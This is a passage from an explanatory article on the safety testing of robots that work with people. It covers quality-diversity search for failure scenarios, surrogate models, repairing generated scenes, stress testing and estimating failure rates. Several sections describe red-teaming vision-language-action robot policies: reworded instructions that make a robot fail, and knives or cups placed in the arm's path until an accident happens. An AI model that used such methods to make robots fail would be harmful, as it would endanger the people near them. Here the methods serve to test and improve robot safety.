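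Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove this for objectives that have the same value everywhere. On a benchmark with a large flat region, CMA-MAE filled 79.3% of the cells and CMA-ME filled 34.5%. The proof doesn't cover objectives that are flat in some places and steep in others, as in most robot tests. Fontaine and Nikolaidis conjecture that the search behaves similarly there once the thresholds approach the best scores available.

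Setting α to 0 makes CMA-MAE ignore the archive and search for the single worst case, and setting it to 1 turns it into CMA-ME. The value in between seems to matter little. On one benchmark, coverage stayed between 76% and 83% for values from 0.001 to 0.1, but fell to 6% at 0 and 44% at 1. A finer grid needs a higher α because each cell gets fewer visits. For a grid with r times as many cells, the equivalent α is 1 − (1 − α)^r, so α = 0.01 on a 100 × 100 grid corresponds to about 0.039 on a 200 × 200 grid. Because of the threshold, a scenario can replace a higher-scoring one in its cell, so the program must keep a separate record of the best scenario for each cell.

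### Generating scenes that could exist

A randomly generated kitchen may have the pot inside the wall or the stove out of the robot's reach. The robot's makers learn nothing from a failure in such a kitchen. Even a physically possible layout may not resemble any real kitchen.

One answer is to have a generative model create the scene. Nikolaidis and his collaborators used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that learns from examples to turn a list of random numbers into a new example of the same kind. The search varies the numbers, and the network turns them into scenes. In an early demonstration, a GAN learned from human-designed levels of the video game *Mario*, and the search looked for levels with different amounts of open sky and different numbers of enemies. The new levels resembled the human ones. More recent image generators, called diffusion models, can produce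 more detailed scenes. If hardly any of the kitchens in the training examples have a distant stove, though, any such model may seldom produce one.

Generated scenes can also be unusable. A level may have no path to the end, or a kitchen may have no pot. In the *Mario* work, the researchers first used validity as the objective, scoring each level by how much of it a game-playing program could complete. The search then couldn't use a different objective, such as how badly the robot did, and it ran many simulations on broken scenes. The researchers later switched to repairing each scene after generating it.

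The repair step uses *mixed-integer programming*, a standard way to find the best solution when some quantities can take any value and others can only be 0 or 1. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied it to a task in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. If the search proposes to put object i at (x_i′, y_i′), the repair program chooses a final position (x_i, y_i) that minimises the total of the squared moves:

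Σ [(x_i − x_i′)² + (y_i − y_i′)²]

It does so under two conditions: every object must lie on a part of the table that both can reach, and no two objects may overlap. Two boxes avoid overlapping if the first is to the left of the second, to its right, in front of it or behind it. The program has a 0-or-1 switch for each possibility and must turn on at least one. For "left of", the condition is

x_i + a_i ≤ x_j − a_j + L(1 − c)

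where a is half the width of a box, c is the switch and L is a very large number. With c = 1, the last term vanishes and the first box must end before the second begins. With c = 0, the large number makes the condition true wherever the boxes are.

Suppose two boxes, each 20 cm wide, overlap by 10 cm because their centres are only 10 cm apart. Moving one box by 10 cm gives a squared distance of 100, but moving each by 5 cm gives a total of 25 + 25 = 50, so the program moves both.

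If the search proposes objects far outside the workspace, the repair program moves them all to the edge, and the search may never explore the middle. Bhatt and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the repair from the objective. Q-DEG does something similar, and its repairs also preserve the meaning of the instruction. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the program moves the bowl and plate closer together until they are next to each other again.

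A valid scene can still contain a task that no robot could complete, so Q-DEG gives a score of zero to any scene in which all four runs fail. This suits Zhao, Chen and colleagues, who want some successful runs from each scene to train the robot on. The rule is risky for a safety test, because a kitchen in which the robot drops the pot nine times out of ten would score zero about two-thirds of the time, and one in which it always drops the pot would always score zero.

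### Replacing some simulations with predictions

A run of the package-labelling task takes a couple of minutes to simulate, so 10,000 runs one after another would take about two weeks. Early in a search, many of these runs simulate scenarios that better ones soon replace. Bhatt and colleagues reduce this waste with a *surrogate model*, a neural network that predicts the objective and measures of a scenario without simulating it.

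To predict well, the network needs examples from all parts of the archive, and a quality diversity search is a good way to produce them. The method therefore alternates between two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the search runs entirely on the network's predictions and fills a temporary archive.
2. In the outer loop, the program takes a selection of scenarios from that archive, repairs them, simulates them and stores them in the real archive according to what actually happened. It adds the results to the training data, retrains the network, empties the temporary archive and returns to the inner loop.

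At first the predictions are poor, and the inner loop collects scenarios that the network wrongly predicts will be failures. Simulating these scenarios and retraining the network on the results corrects the errors that the search had exploited. Emptying the temporary archive each time also helps, because each retrained network leads the search to different cells. The network first predicts maps of where the robot and the person will spend their time, then uses these maps to predict the objective and measures. In earlier work with computer games, Nikolaidis and his collaborators found that such an intermediate map was essential for good results.

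The predictions don't have to be very accurate. In Bhatt and colleagues' tests, only 2–4% of scenarios landed in the cell that the network had predicted, and on average they missed by 6 to 11 cells, counting horizontal and vertical distance together. But the scenarios were still spread widely. The program files each one under its simulated result, so a wrong prediction can't put a false failure into the real archive. The program can still miss true failures, because it never simulates scenarios that the network wrongly dismisses.

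The surrogate also takes computing time. It saved time overall on the package task, but on the joystick task, where a simulation lasts only seconds, it took longer than the simpler methods to reach the same result.

A neural network has another advantage over a simulator: it can supply *gradients*, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the objective or a measure. Most simulators of robots and people cannot. A family of methods that includes CMA-MEGA, and CMA-MAEGA with the gradual threshold, uses gradients to build new scenarios. With two measures, the formula is:

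θ′ = θ + c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + c₂∇m₂

The symbol ∇ (nabla) marks a gradient. Instead of choosing a change for every parameter, the search chooses only three numbers: how far to move towards a worse outcome (c₀), and how far to move along each measure (c₁ and c₂). With a surrogate, the gradients are only as good as the network's predictions. In the three settings that Bhatt and colleagues tried, the gradient version did better in one, did worse in another, and showed no clear difference in the third.

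### More parameters and more measures

A kitchen with more objects and more people needs more parameters. The covariance matrix in CMA-ES has an entry for every pair of parameters, so the computation in each step grows with the square of their number. Q-DEG uses 25 parameters for the positions of objects, the camera, the light and the colours, so the matrix has 325 separate entries. With 250 parameters it would have 31,375. In one image-generation benchmark with 9,216 parameters, Fontaine and Nikolaidis left out CMA-ME and CMA-MAE because the matrix would have been too large.

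*Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) presents versions of CMA-MAE that replace the full matrix with an approximation that takes less computation. One version keeps a step size for each parameter but drops the record of which parameters should change together. According to Nikolaidis, these versions perform nearly as well as the original in many settings, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The gradient methods avoid the problem of a large matrix because theirs covers only a few coefficients.

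Adding more measures is harder. With 100 intervals per measure, two measures give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million, so 10,000 simulations could fill at most one cell in 10,000 of the larger archive. The tester can instead fix the number of cells and spread their centres evenly, a technique called *centroidal Voronoi tessellation*. But each cell then covers a wider range as measures are added. With 10,000 cells, each spans about 1% of the range of every measure when there are two measures, and about 40% when there are ten, so a small change to a stored scenario will hardly ever reach a new cell.

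*Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects CMA-MAE. On a benchmark with ten measures, the 540 candidates produced each round eventually landed in only about 30 cells. All candidates in a cell have the same threshold, so if their objectives are also equal, the search can't distinguish which is closer to unexplored territory. Tjanaka and colleagues replace the per-cell thresholds with a neural network that predicts a smoothly varying threshold for every point, so two candidates in the same cell can have different improvements. They report that their method outperforms CMA-MAE on benchmarks and image tasks, but it still uses cells to store the results.

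*Density Descent for Diversity Optimization* (Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that estimates how densely the existing solutions fill each part of the measure space, without dividing it into cells, and moves the search towards the emptier parts. The method ignores the objective, so it would collect varied kitchens whether or not anything went wrong in them.

*Soft Quality-Diversity* brings the objective back in. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compare each solution to a lamp that lights up the measure space around it. Its brightness is its objective, and the light fades with distance. At any point b, the value of a collection is the brightest light that reaches it:

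v(b) = max over n of fₙ exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

Here bₙ is the position of solution n in the measure space, and σ sets how far its light spreads. The total light over the whole space is the *Soft QD Score*. As σ shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the ordinary sum over a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that optimising this total directly is intractable, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler lower bound:

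Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The first sum rewards high objectives. The second runs over all pairs of solutions and penalises those that lie close together, with γ (gamma) setting how quickly the penalty shrinks with distance. Two failures that each score 100 are together worth 100 if their measures are identical, 163 if their measures are a distance γ apart and 198 at twice that distance.

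The approximation is poor when solutions are close together. Three identical failures would be worth 300 − 300 = 0, although their true value is 100, the same as a single failure. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out that the penalty makes solutions spread out, which reduces this kind of error.

On benchmarks with four measures, the best grid-based gradient methods scored slightly higher than SQUAD. With 16 measures, SQUAD had the highest scores, although its lead over CMA-MAEGA on the standard sum over cells was not statistically significant. The tests used mathematical functions and images, and SQUAD needs gradients of both the objective and the measures. For a robot working with a person, those gradients would have to come from a surrogate, and these results don't show how well that would work.

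### Choosing the measures

The choice of measures determines which failures the archive separates. Bhatt and colleagues wanted to find delays with different causes in the package task, so they measured the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong guess about the person's goal. The resulting archive ranged from delays that followed a wrong guess to delays in which the robot had guessed correctly and something else went wrong. A search for the longest delay alone might have missed the second kind.

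Each cell holds only one scenario, so when two different failures have similar measures and fall in the same cell, the archive keeps only the one with the higher score. For example, the kitchen robot might both drop a pot and hit the user's hand at the same distance from the stove, but the archive would show only one of these failures. A single fault can also fill many cells. One missing check on the weight of the load could fill a hundred cells with dropped pots. The number of failures in an archive is therefore not a count of faults. It is also not a failure rate, because the search looks for rare combinations as readily as common ones.

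Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend choosing measures in stages. In the joystick test, they expected failures when the bottles were close together or the user steered badly. The search also found failures with nearly perfect steering when one bottle stood directly behind the other. Neither measure described that arrangement, so they suggest adding one that does and searching again. Many scenarios also clustered at the top of the scale for user rationality, because the scale had an upper limit and rationality does not. Adjusting the limits during the search could spread these scenarios out.

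Some recent methods reduce the need to design measures by hand. In a method by Tjanaka and colleagues, the user supplies a collection of images and the algorithm searches for a solution to match each one. In one demonstration, photographs of landscapes replaced measures such as temperature, and the search produced pictures of hikers dressed for each place. A tester might supply photographs of real kitchens in the same way, but Tjanaka and colleagues did not try the method with robots.

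Q-DEG takes its measures from the robot's policy. It records the activity in the network's last layer before the robot chooses its first movement, reduces the result to two numbers and divides their range into a 100 × 100 grid. Two scenes fall into different cells if the policy responds to them differently. This can reveal differences that a tester would not have thought of, but the axes have no plain meaning, so the archive doesn't show directly whether failures come with clutter, poor light or distance. The recording also covers only the start of each run. A kitchen could look identical at that moment whether its user is attentive or will later forget the water. The two scenes would then share a cell, and the archive would have no dimension for human forgetfulness, one of the two causes of the pot accident.

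## What the searches found in robots

### An arm steered by joystick

The arm in the joystick test ran a published method called *hindsight optimisation*, which estimates how likely each object is to be the person's target, moves towards the likely ones and adds the person's joystick command. Earlier studies had shown that the method made grasping more efficient, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis had found it reliable in a range of settings.

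The researchers looked for the robot's failures with random sampling, MAP-Elites, and CMA-ES, which looks for the slowest run. Each search simulated 10,000 scenarios and was repeated five times. A search took about 20 minutes with 100 simulations running in parallel. CMA-ES filled 38.9% of the cells in a grid of bottle distance and steering deviation, less than random sampling did, because it kept returning to the same few bad regions. When the researchers put a third bottle on the table, MAP-Elites filled 57.4% of the cells, random sampling 41.9%, and CMA-ES 34.5%.

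A user who steered badly could make the arm confident about the wrong bottle. When one bottle stood behind the other, the arm could also fail with nearly perfect steering, because it stopped at the near bottle on its way to the far one. It stayed there while the simulated user kept steering towards the far one.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the arm's cost function, the penalty that its program is designed to keep low. The penalty was constant when the hand was far from a bottle, but within a fixed distance it was smaller and shrank steadily as the hand approached. Reaching for the near bottle therefore carried a much lower penalty than reaching for the far one, and the program calculated that the near one was almost certainly the target. When they removed the shrinking part, the arm reached the right bottle both in this example and in one where the steering was bad.

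Two examples can't show that the correction works across the whole archive. The shrinking penalty was meant to help the user line up the hand with an object, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest keeping it but having it begin at a distance that depends on how far apart the objects are. The makers would need to run the search again on the corrected arm, whichever correction they choose.

The simulated user also contributed to the failure. Its joystick command grew weaker as the hand neared the next point on its path, so the arm's own movement could cancel it out. When the researchers made the simulated user push as hard as possible, the arm came free. They conclude that a real user would always reach the bottle eventually, but would have to push against the robot's movement to do it. The ten-second timeouts in the archive therefore reflect a real fault but make its consequences look worse than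 they would be.

The same search can compare two robots. *Linear policy blending* mixes the user's command with the robot's. If the user steers to the left of an obstacle and the robot to the right, each path is safe but the mixture can run straight into it. The search found such collisions even with a nearly perfect user, as earlier theoretical work had predicted. Hindsight optimisation avoided them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced some of the scenarios from their search on a real robot arm, with a person at the joystick.

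### Kitchens that change the teamwork

In the joystick test, the position of one bottle could determine whether the arm succeeded. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021), Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues studied how the layout of a whole room affects the way a person and a robot work together. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks have to deliver two soups. For each soup, the cooks must carry three onions to a pot one at a time, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and take the soup to the serving counter.

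The first experiment searched generated and repaired kitchens for ones where the team worked quickly, rather than for failures. It measured how the two cooks differed in onions carried, plates carried and soups delivered.

Both cooks followed a joint plan that the program had worked out in advance. In some kitchens, the onions, dishes, pot and counter lay along a narrow corridor, and the best plan left all the work to the cook inside it. In others, both cooks could easily reach everything and shared the work evenly. The fastest of these shared kitchens had all the equipment close together. That layout worked less well when the cooks had no joint plan and the robot had to infer what its partner was doing. The simulated partner in those tests took the most urgent job, without planning ahead or taking account of the robot.

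Fontaine and colleagues then ran an online study with people. The robot ran the same algorithm in every kitchen, but the division of work differed greatly between kitchens. *Fluency*, or how smoothly the partners' actions fit together, also showed statistically significant differences. These results provide evidence for what the pot example only illustrates, that a good trial in one kitchen is weak evidence about another. However, the participants were playing a game on a screen, and people standing next to a moving arm may behave differently.

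### A person and a robot at one table

In the package-labelling task of Bhatt and colleagues, the person works in the robot's workspace. Three boxes lie on an L-shaped table. The person must label each box and the robot must stamp each one, but they can't work on the same box at once. The person picks up a label and heads for the matching box, whatever the robot does. The robot estimates which box that is and heads for the nearest other box that still needs a stamp. A run ends when all the boxes are finished or after 100 seconds.

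Bhatt and colleagues compared five search methods in three settings. One was the joystick test. The other two used the package task, one measuring the robot's worst wrong guess and the smallest distance between boxes, and the other measuring the length of the robot's path and the time the partners spent waiting for each other. Each search had 10,000 simulations. The researchers ran the two surrogate methods five times each and the others ten times each. The table gives the average sum of the objectives over all cells, to the nearest hundred seconds.

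| Search | Joystick | Packages: box distance and wrong guesses | Packages: path length and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,600 | 62,400 | 13,900 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,800 | 67,700 | 18,400 |
| CMA-MAE | 18,000 | 87,400 | 15,600 |
| Surrogate | 21,000 | 113,000 | 18,700 |
| Surrogate with gradients | 21,400 | 106,900 | 19,300 |
| Every cell at the time limit | 25,000 | 175,500 | 100,000 |

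The last row is a theoretical maximum that may be unreachable, since some combinations of measures may be impossible. In the first two settings, both surrogate methods did significantly better than the other three. In the third, they did not significantly beat MAP-Elites. Bhatt and colleagues explain that small random shifts of the boxes, which MAP-Elites makes, are enough to produce many different path lengths.

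In the earlier study, Fontaine and Nikolaidis observed that the arm worked efficiently when the bottles were far apart and the user steered almost perfectly. In the later joystick experiment, MAP-Elites again found no failures under those conditions, but the surrogate searches did, with the same number of simulations. A part of the archive may therefore have no failures only because the search was too weak to find them.

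In the main package tests, the search moved only the boxes, and the simulated person always followed the same policy. Bhatt and colleagues ran an extra test in which the search could also change the person's speed and rationality. The surrogate without gradients scored 120,800, but CMA-MAE scored 120,700 without any surrogate, and the surrogate with gradients scored only 106,600. The researchers suspect that small changes in the person affect the outcome much more than small shifts of a box, making the outcome harder to predict. If so, surrogates may be least useful for tests that depend on exploring human behaviour.

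This wider search found broadly the same kinds of failure. But Bhatt and colleagues had limited how slow and irrational the person could be, so that the delays it found would not all be due to an unrealistic user. With wider limits, the search might have found other kinds of failure. The kitchen robot's makers would face the same choice when deciding how forgetful a simulated user can be.

One delay happened because the robot was late to guess where the person was going. The person had finished box 1 and the robot had finished box 3, so the robot still needed boxes 1 and 2, and box 2 was closer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot gave a 40% chance that the person would go to box 2 and a 30% chance for each of the other boxes. Box 2 was then the person's most likely target, but the robot still headed mainly for it because there was a 60% chance it would be free. When the robot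 realised that the person was going there too, it had to travel all the way back to box 1.

Another delay occurred because the robot's straight path between the two parts of the table brought its arm close to the limit of its joints or to hitting itself, so it had to stop and plan a new route. A wrong guess didn't cause this delay, since the robot never gave more than a 30% chance to a wrong box. Wrong guesses can also be harmless. In one run, the robot gave 90% to a wrong box and the team still finished in 77 seconds, a fairly average time. When the researchers reversed the objective to look for fast runs, they found one that took 31 seconds even though the robot gave 80% to a wrong box, because the boxes were so close together that it could quickly switch.

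Some failures came only from mistakes in the simulation. For instance, small errors in the file describing the robot's body put certain boxes out of the simulated arm's reach, although the real arm could reach them. Bhatt and colleagues corrected these errors. A search for bad outcomes finds such mistakes easily because a box the robot can never reach produces the longest possible delay. Testers who don't replay the stored runs could easily count these cases as failures of the robot.

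The researchers recreated four scenarios with a physical arm to check that the remaining failures were real. They chose the late guess, the joint-limit delay, the harmless wrong guess and a run in which both partners ended up needing the last box. A user copied the simulated person's movements while a sensor tracked the user's hand.

Bhatt and colleagues claim only that the failures will occur in the real world if users act in a certain way. The user in the four runs was following a script, so the runs don't show how often people would move that way unprompted. A study of that would have to let people work with the robot freely, and the researchers point out that it would need a very large number of participants and protection against unexpected robot movements. If one session in 1,000 produced the late guess, for example, it would take about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing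 it at least once.

### Robots that follow instructions

When the joystick arm failed, its developers could find the responsible term in its program. A VLA has no such term, because a neural network has learned the whole process of turning camera images and instructions into movement. Since 2025, several groups have searched for failures in such learned policies by changing one part of the scenario at a time.

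*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DIG, a method that searches for varied instructions that describe the task accurately but still make the robot fail. For example, a robot that understands "put the pot back on the stove" might fail when its owner says "return the pan to the hob". This kind of search covers differences in how people word their requests, but not in how they move or what they forget.

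Q-DEG changes 25 properties of the scene and keeps the instruction fixed. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested it on three VLAs (π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5) in ten simulated pick-and-place tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each search was limited to 3,200 rollouts, enough to run 800 scenes four times each. A scene counted as a useful find if the robot failed at least once and succeeded at least once.

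The researchers compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES, which looked only for high failure rates, and with random changes close to the default scene. Q-DEG's scenes differed more from each other in appearance, and on π0.5, the hardest of the three models to make fail, it also found the most scenes. When random changes covered the full permitted range, none of the scenes for π0-FAST counted, because the robot consistently failed.

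Zhao, Chen and colleagues then retrained each VLA on its own shortest successful run from each scene that Q-DEG had found. They added some of the original training data to limit forgetting, and held out 20% of each method's scenes for testing. The table shows success rates before and after retraining.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
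| Found by random changes | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Found by CMA-ES | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

π0.5's score fell from 98.4% on the benchmark to 38.0% in slightly different scenes, so a nearly perfect benchmark score doesn't rule out many failures in similar scenes. The search selected these scenes for their failures, so the 38.0% doesn't apply to similar scenes in general.

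The researchers ran each scene only four times, so some scenes also got into the test sets because of chance failures. In the scenes found by random changes, π0.5 had succeeded in at most 75% of the original runs, but it succeeded in 77.4% when the researchers ran those scenes again.

The researchers also tested whether retraining in simulation helps a real robot. A Kinova arm had to move its gripper to a bowl in the middle of a table or to one next to a plate. They first trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task, then searched for failures with 832 rollouts and retrained it. For a fair comparison, they gave the original policy the same amount of further training on its demonstrations. They ran 20 trials for each policy and task.

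The original policy often moved towards an empty part of the table, while the Q-DEG version went to the target bowl more consistently. Twenty trials give only a rough success rate. If a policy succeeds in 15 of them, its true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%. The trials also didn't test whether the scenes that made the robot fail in simulation would make it fail on a real table.

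Q-DEG can reveal that a robot depends too much on the camera angle. But its scenes contain no people, so it gives no evidence about how the robot behaves when someone is present, for example when they reach for the same bowl, move it halfway through the task or walk into the arm's path.

Two other projects have more directly tested the failures they found on real robots. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for the small deformation of an object that most reduces a robot's success while leaving the object recognisable, for example as a USB plug. In simulation, one policy inserted the normal plug 96% of the time and two deformed plugs 25% and 45% of the time. The researchers then printed the deformed plugs and tried each one 40 times on a real arm. The arm inserted the normal plug 90% of the time and the deformed plugs 22.5% and 55% of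 the time.

These measurements are much better than four recreated scenarios can provide, and they agree with the simulation to within about ten percentage points. The comparison was also easier to make, because a printed plug keeps the same shape for all 40 trials, while a person would have to repeat the same scripted movements each time. Goel and colleagues warn that the agreement may not hold for other tasks and objects.

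*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a dangerous or fragile object to the scene and moves it towards the arm's path until an accident happens, such as the robot picking up a knife or knocking over a cup. Within ten adjustments, the chosen accident happened in 64.9% of runs with OpenVLA, the weakest of six models, and in 95.5% with π0.5. On real arms, with a knife lying on the target object or cups standing in the way, it happened in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

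Zhang and colleagues suggest that robots that follow instructions better may be more likely to cause accidents. A simpler explanation is that weak robots often fail before they get near the knife, and the researchers give a similar explanation for some of OpenVLA's low figures. The rates measure how well the search can place an obstacle, so they can't be used to estimate how often people leave knives on top of cups.

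### Training on the failures

After a robot has trained on a failure, retesting it in the same scenario shows little about how it will handle new ones. Goel and colleagues retrained their policy separately on each deformed plug. On the real arm, success rose from 22.5% to 90% with the first plug and from 55% to 82.5% with the second, while the normal plug still worked about as well as before. Each policy was tested on the same shape it had trained on, so the result shows that retraining repaired those two cases, but either policy might still fail on a third shape.

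Testing on scenes kept out of training, as in the Q-DEG experiment, is better but still has a weakness. The search creates new scenes by varying earlier ones, so a test scene may be nearly a copy of a training scene. Scenes found by a different method are a harder test, and on those the benefits of training on Q-DEG's scenes varied widely. OpenVLA-OFT improved by 30 percentage points on scenes found by CMA-ES, more than it did on Q-DEG's own. π0.5 improved by 43.8 points on Q-DEG's scenes but by only 3 on those from CMA-ES.

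When the researchers instead retrained π0.5 on scenes made by random changes, its success on Q-DEG's test scenes still rose from 38.0% to 61.8%. This much simpler method was therefore enough for more than half of the 43.8-point improvement.

The loss on the default tasks is easy to underestimate. A fall from 98.4% to 95.6% over 500 trials means 22 failures instead of 8, nearly three times as many. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the robot meets scenes like the difficult ones. If a share w of its work is like Q-DEG's test scenes and the rest is like the default tasks, retraining raises overall success when

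43.8w > 2.8(1 − w)

which means when w is above about 6%. The search can't supply that number.

Retraining also makes the old archive out of date, since it maps the old policy's failures. The new policy may fail in scenes where the old one succeeded, as the default tasks show. The makers therefore need a new search, preferably with different measures or a different method, and should set aside some of its results before anyone trains on them. They can still rerun the old failures after every update to check that none has come back, which software engineers call regression testing.

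A fix is easier to check when engineers understand the fault. After correcting the joystick arm's cost function, they can work out which other arrangements of bottles the change should affect, and test those. After retraining a VLA, they can only rely on the test results.

Zhang and colleagues used the failures they found to train a separate guard instead of retraining the robot's policy. The guard reads the policy's internal activity and stops the arm when it predicts an accident. It cut the accident rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks used in its training, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two tasks that were not. It also lowered the robot's success rate in harmless scenes, by 4 percentage points on the training tasks and 10 on the unseen ones. The unseen tasks better indicate what to expect in a new kitchen, where the guard would still miss many accidents. Because the guard depends on the policy's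 internal activity, it may also miss a knife for the same reason the policy does.

Scenes that one robot has trained on can still test another. Zhang and colleagues adjusted scenes to cause accidents with one model, then ran them on the other five. A single run led to the accident about 38% to 69% of the time, depending on the pair of models. A shared collection of such scenes could give developers a low-effort first test, as long as they don't also train on it.

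## Finding likely failures and estimating how often they happen

From an archive of failures, the kitchen robot's makers can learn that the arm drops a full pot at a long reach, but not whether to expect this once a week or once a century. For that they need to know how probable each situation is. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks that use such probabilities differently. They use the word *disturbance* for anything in the surroundings that can upset the system, such as noise in a camera or a person's next step. If x is the whole sequence of disturbances in one run, and p(x) is its probability in real use, the tasks are:

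- *falsification*: find any x that makes the system fail
- *most-likely failure analysis*: among all the x that make it fail, find the one with the highest p(x)
- *failure probability estimation*: add up p(x) over all the x that make it fail

Falsification doesn't need p(x), but a random search seldom finds a rare failure, so testers guide the search by scoring how close each run came to failing. Suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If they pass 700 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, the margins are 200 and 50 feet, and the standard score is the larger of the two. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with larger numerical values can dominate such a score. Losing ten feet of vertical separation would bring these aircraft closer to breaking the rule, but the score would stay at 200.

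### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a second program that acts as an adversary. At each time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, the simulator and the system under test respond, and the adversary receives a reward. It learns by trial and error which disturbances earn the highest total reward. The adversary can respond to what the system does during a run, for example by making a pedestrian stop when the car brakes, unlike searches that fix every scenario parameter beforehand.

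The reward at each step depends on the state s of the simulation and the adversary's action a:

- 0 if the run has reached a failure
- −α − βf(s) if time has run out without a failure
- −g(a) − ηh(s) at every other step

The penalty α is very large, so even a very unlikely failure gets a higher reward than no failure. The terms f and h are optional hints that speed up training. The term g(a) steers the adversary toward probable actions. Koren and colleagues recommend making it proportional to log P(a), where P(a) is the probability of the action. Because the formula subtracts g(a), the constant of proportionality has to be negative so that less probable actions reduce the reward more.

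The penalty uses a logarithm because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. Suppose a pedestrian can get in front of the car through one sudden leap with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or through three hesitations with a probability of 1 in 10 each. If the penalty for each step is −ln P(a), the total is 9.2 for the leap and 3 × 2.3 = 6.9 for the hesitations. The adversary therefore selects the hesitations, which are ten times as likely.

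In Koren and colleagues' crosswalk example, a car starts 35 metres from the crossing at 11.2 metres per second, while a pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks at 1 metre per second. The adversary controls the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. It loses 100,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 10,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The distance term teaches the adversary to bring the two closer together even before it has caused a collision.

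For g(a), this example uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action is from the average, relative to the usual spread. This distance isn't quite the logarithm of a probability, so the adversary could settle on a failure that is far from the most likely. One movement four standard deviations from the average gets the same total penalty as four movements of one standard deviation each. But if movements follow a bell curve, the four smaller movements are about 400 times as likely as one extreme movement and three average ones.

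The method has also found failures in ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The simulator used for these tests models the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots. Controlling everything directly would have been complicated, so the adversary chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators, and the simulator calculated how likely the resulting events were. In one of the failures it found, the pilots' responses to the software's advice brought two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

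Koren and colleagues argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This bound applies to each sequence of events separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, a million others that are half as likely add up to one in 2,000. The bound also holds only if the adversary has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that it can get stuck on a less likely one. A likely failure may also not be the system's fault, and Corso and colleagues describe a variant of the method that penalises simulated road users for breaking traffic laws.

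An adversary that has found one failure tends to repeat it. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) lower the reward for the most decisive step of each failure the adversary has learned, so that it tries something else. They also save time by combining a fast, crude simulator with a slow, accurate one. The adversary learns in the crude simulator, moves to the accurate one when it has enough data, and returns to the crude one when it reaches unfamiliar situations. At the end, they discard any failure that can't happen in the accurate simulator.

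The test used a 4 × 4 grid where the adversary tried to block or hit another agent on its way to a goal. The accurate simulator included puddles that slowed both agents down, and the crude one left out this effect. Over 25 trials, using both simulators found up to six times as many failures per sample early in the search, but the advantage disappeared as learning finished. Lowering the reward for known failures increased the number found by up to about 15%. Two agents on this grid have only 256 combinations of positions, so the experiment demonstrates the idea but is only weak evidence that it would work in a kitchen.

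### Counting rare failures

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate μ is to draw n scenarios according to their real probabilities, run them, and divide the number of failures by n. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(μ(1 − μ)/n). Dividing by μ gives the relative error, which for small μ is about

1/√(nμ)

A relative error of 10% therefore requires nμ = 100, or about 100 failures. If the robot fails once in 100,000 meals, getting that many failures takes about ten million simulated meals. The estimate then has about a two-thirds chance of being within 10% of the true rate. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 38 million meals.

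*Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous situations are common. To correct for this, the tester multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x), called its weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [1 if run i fails, otherwise 0] × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose a distant stove and a forgotten full pot coincide in one real meal in 100,000, and the robot then always drops the pot. The tester includes this combination in a quarter of the simulated meals, so each drop gets a weight of 0.00001/0.25 = 0.00004. Out of 300 runs, about 75 will end in a drop, and the estimate is (75/300) × 0.00004 = 0.00001, which matches the real rate. The relative error is 10%, which would take ten million runs to reach if the combination came up only as often as it does in real meals.

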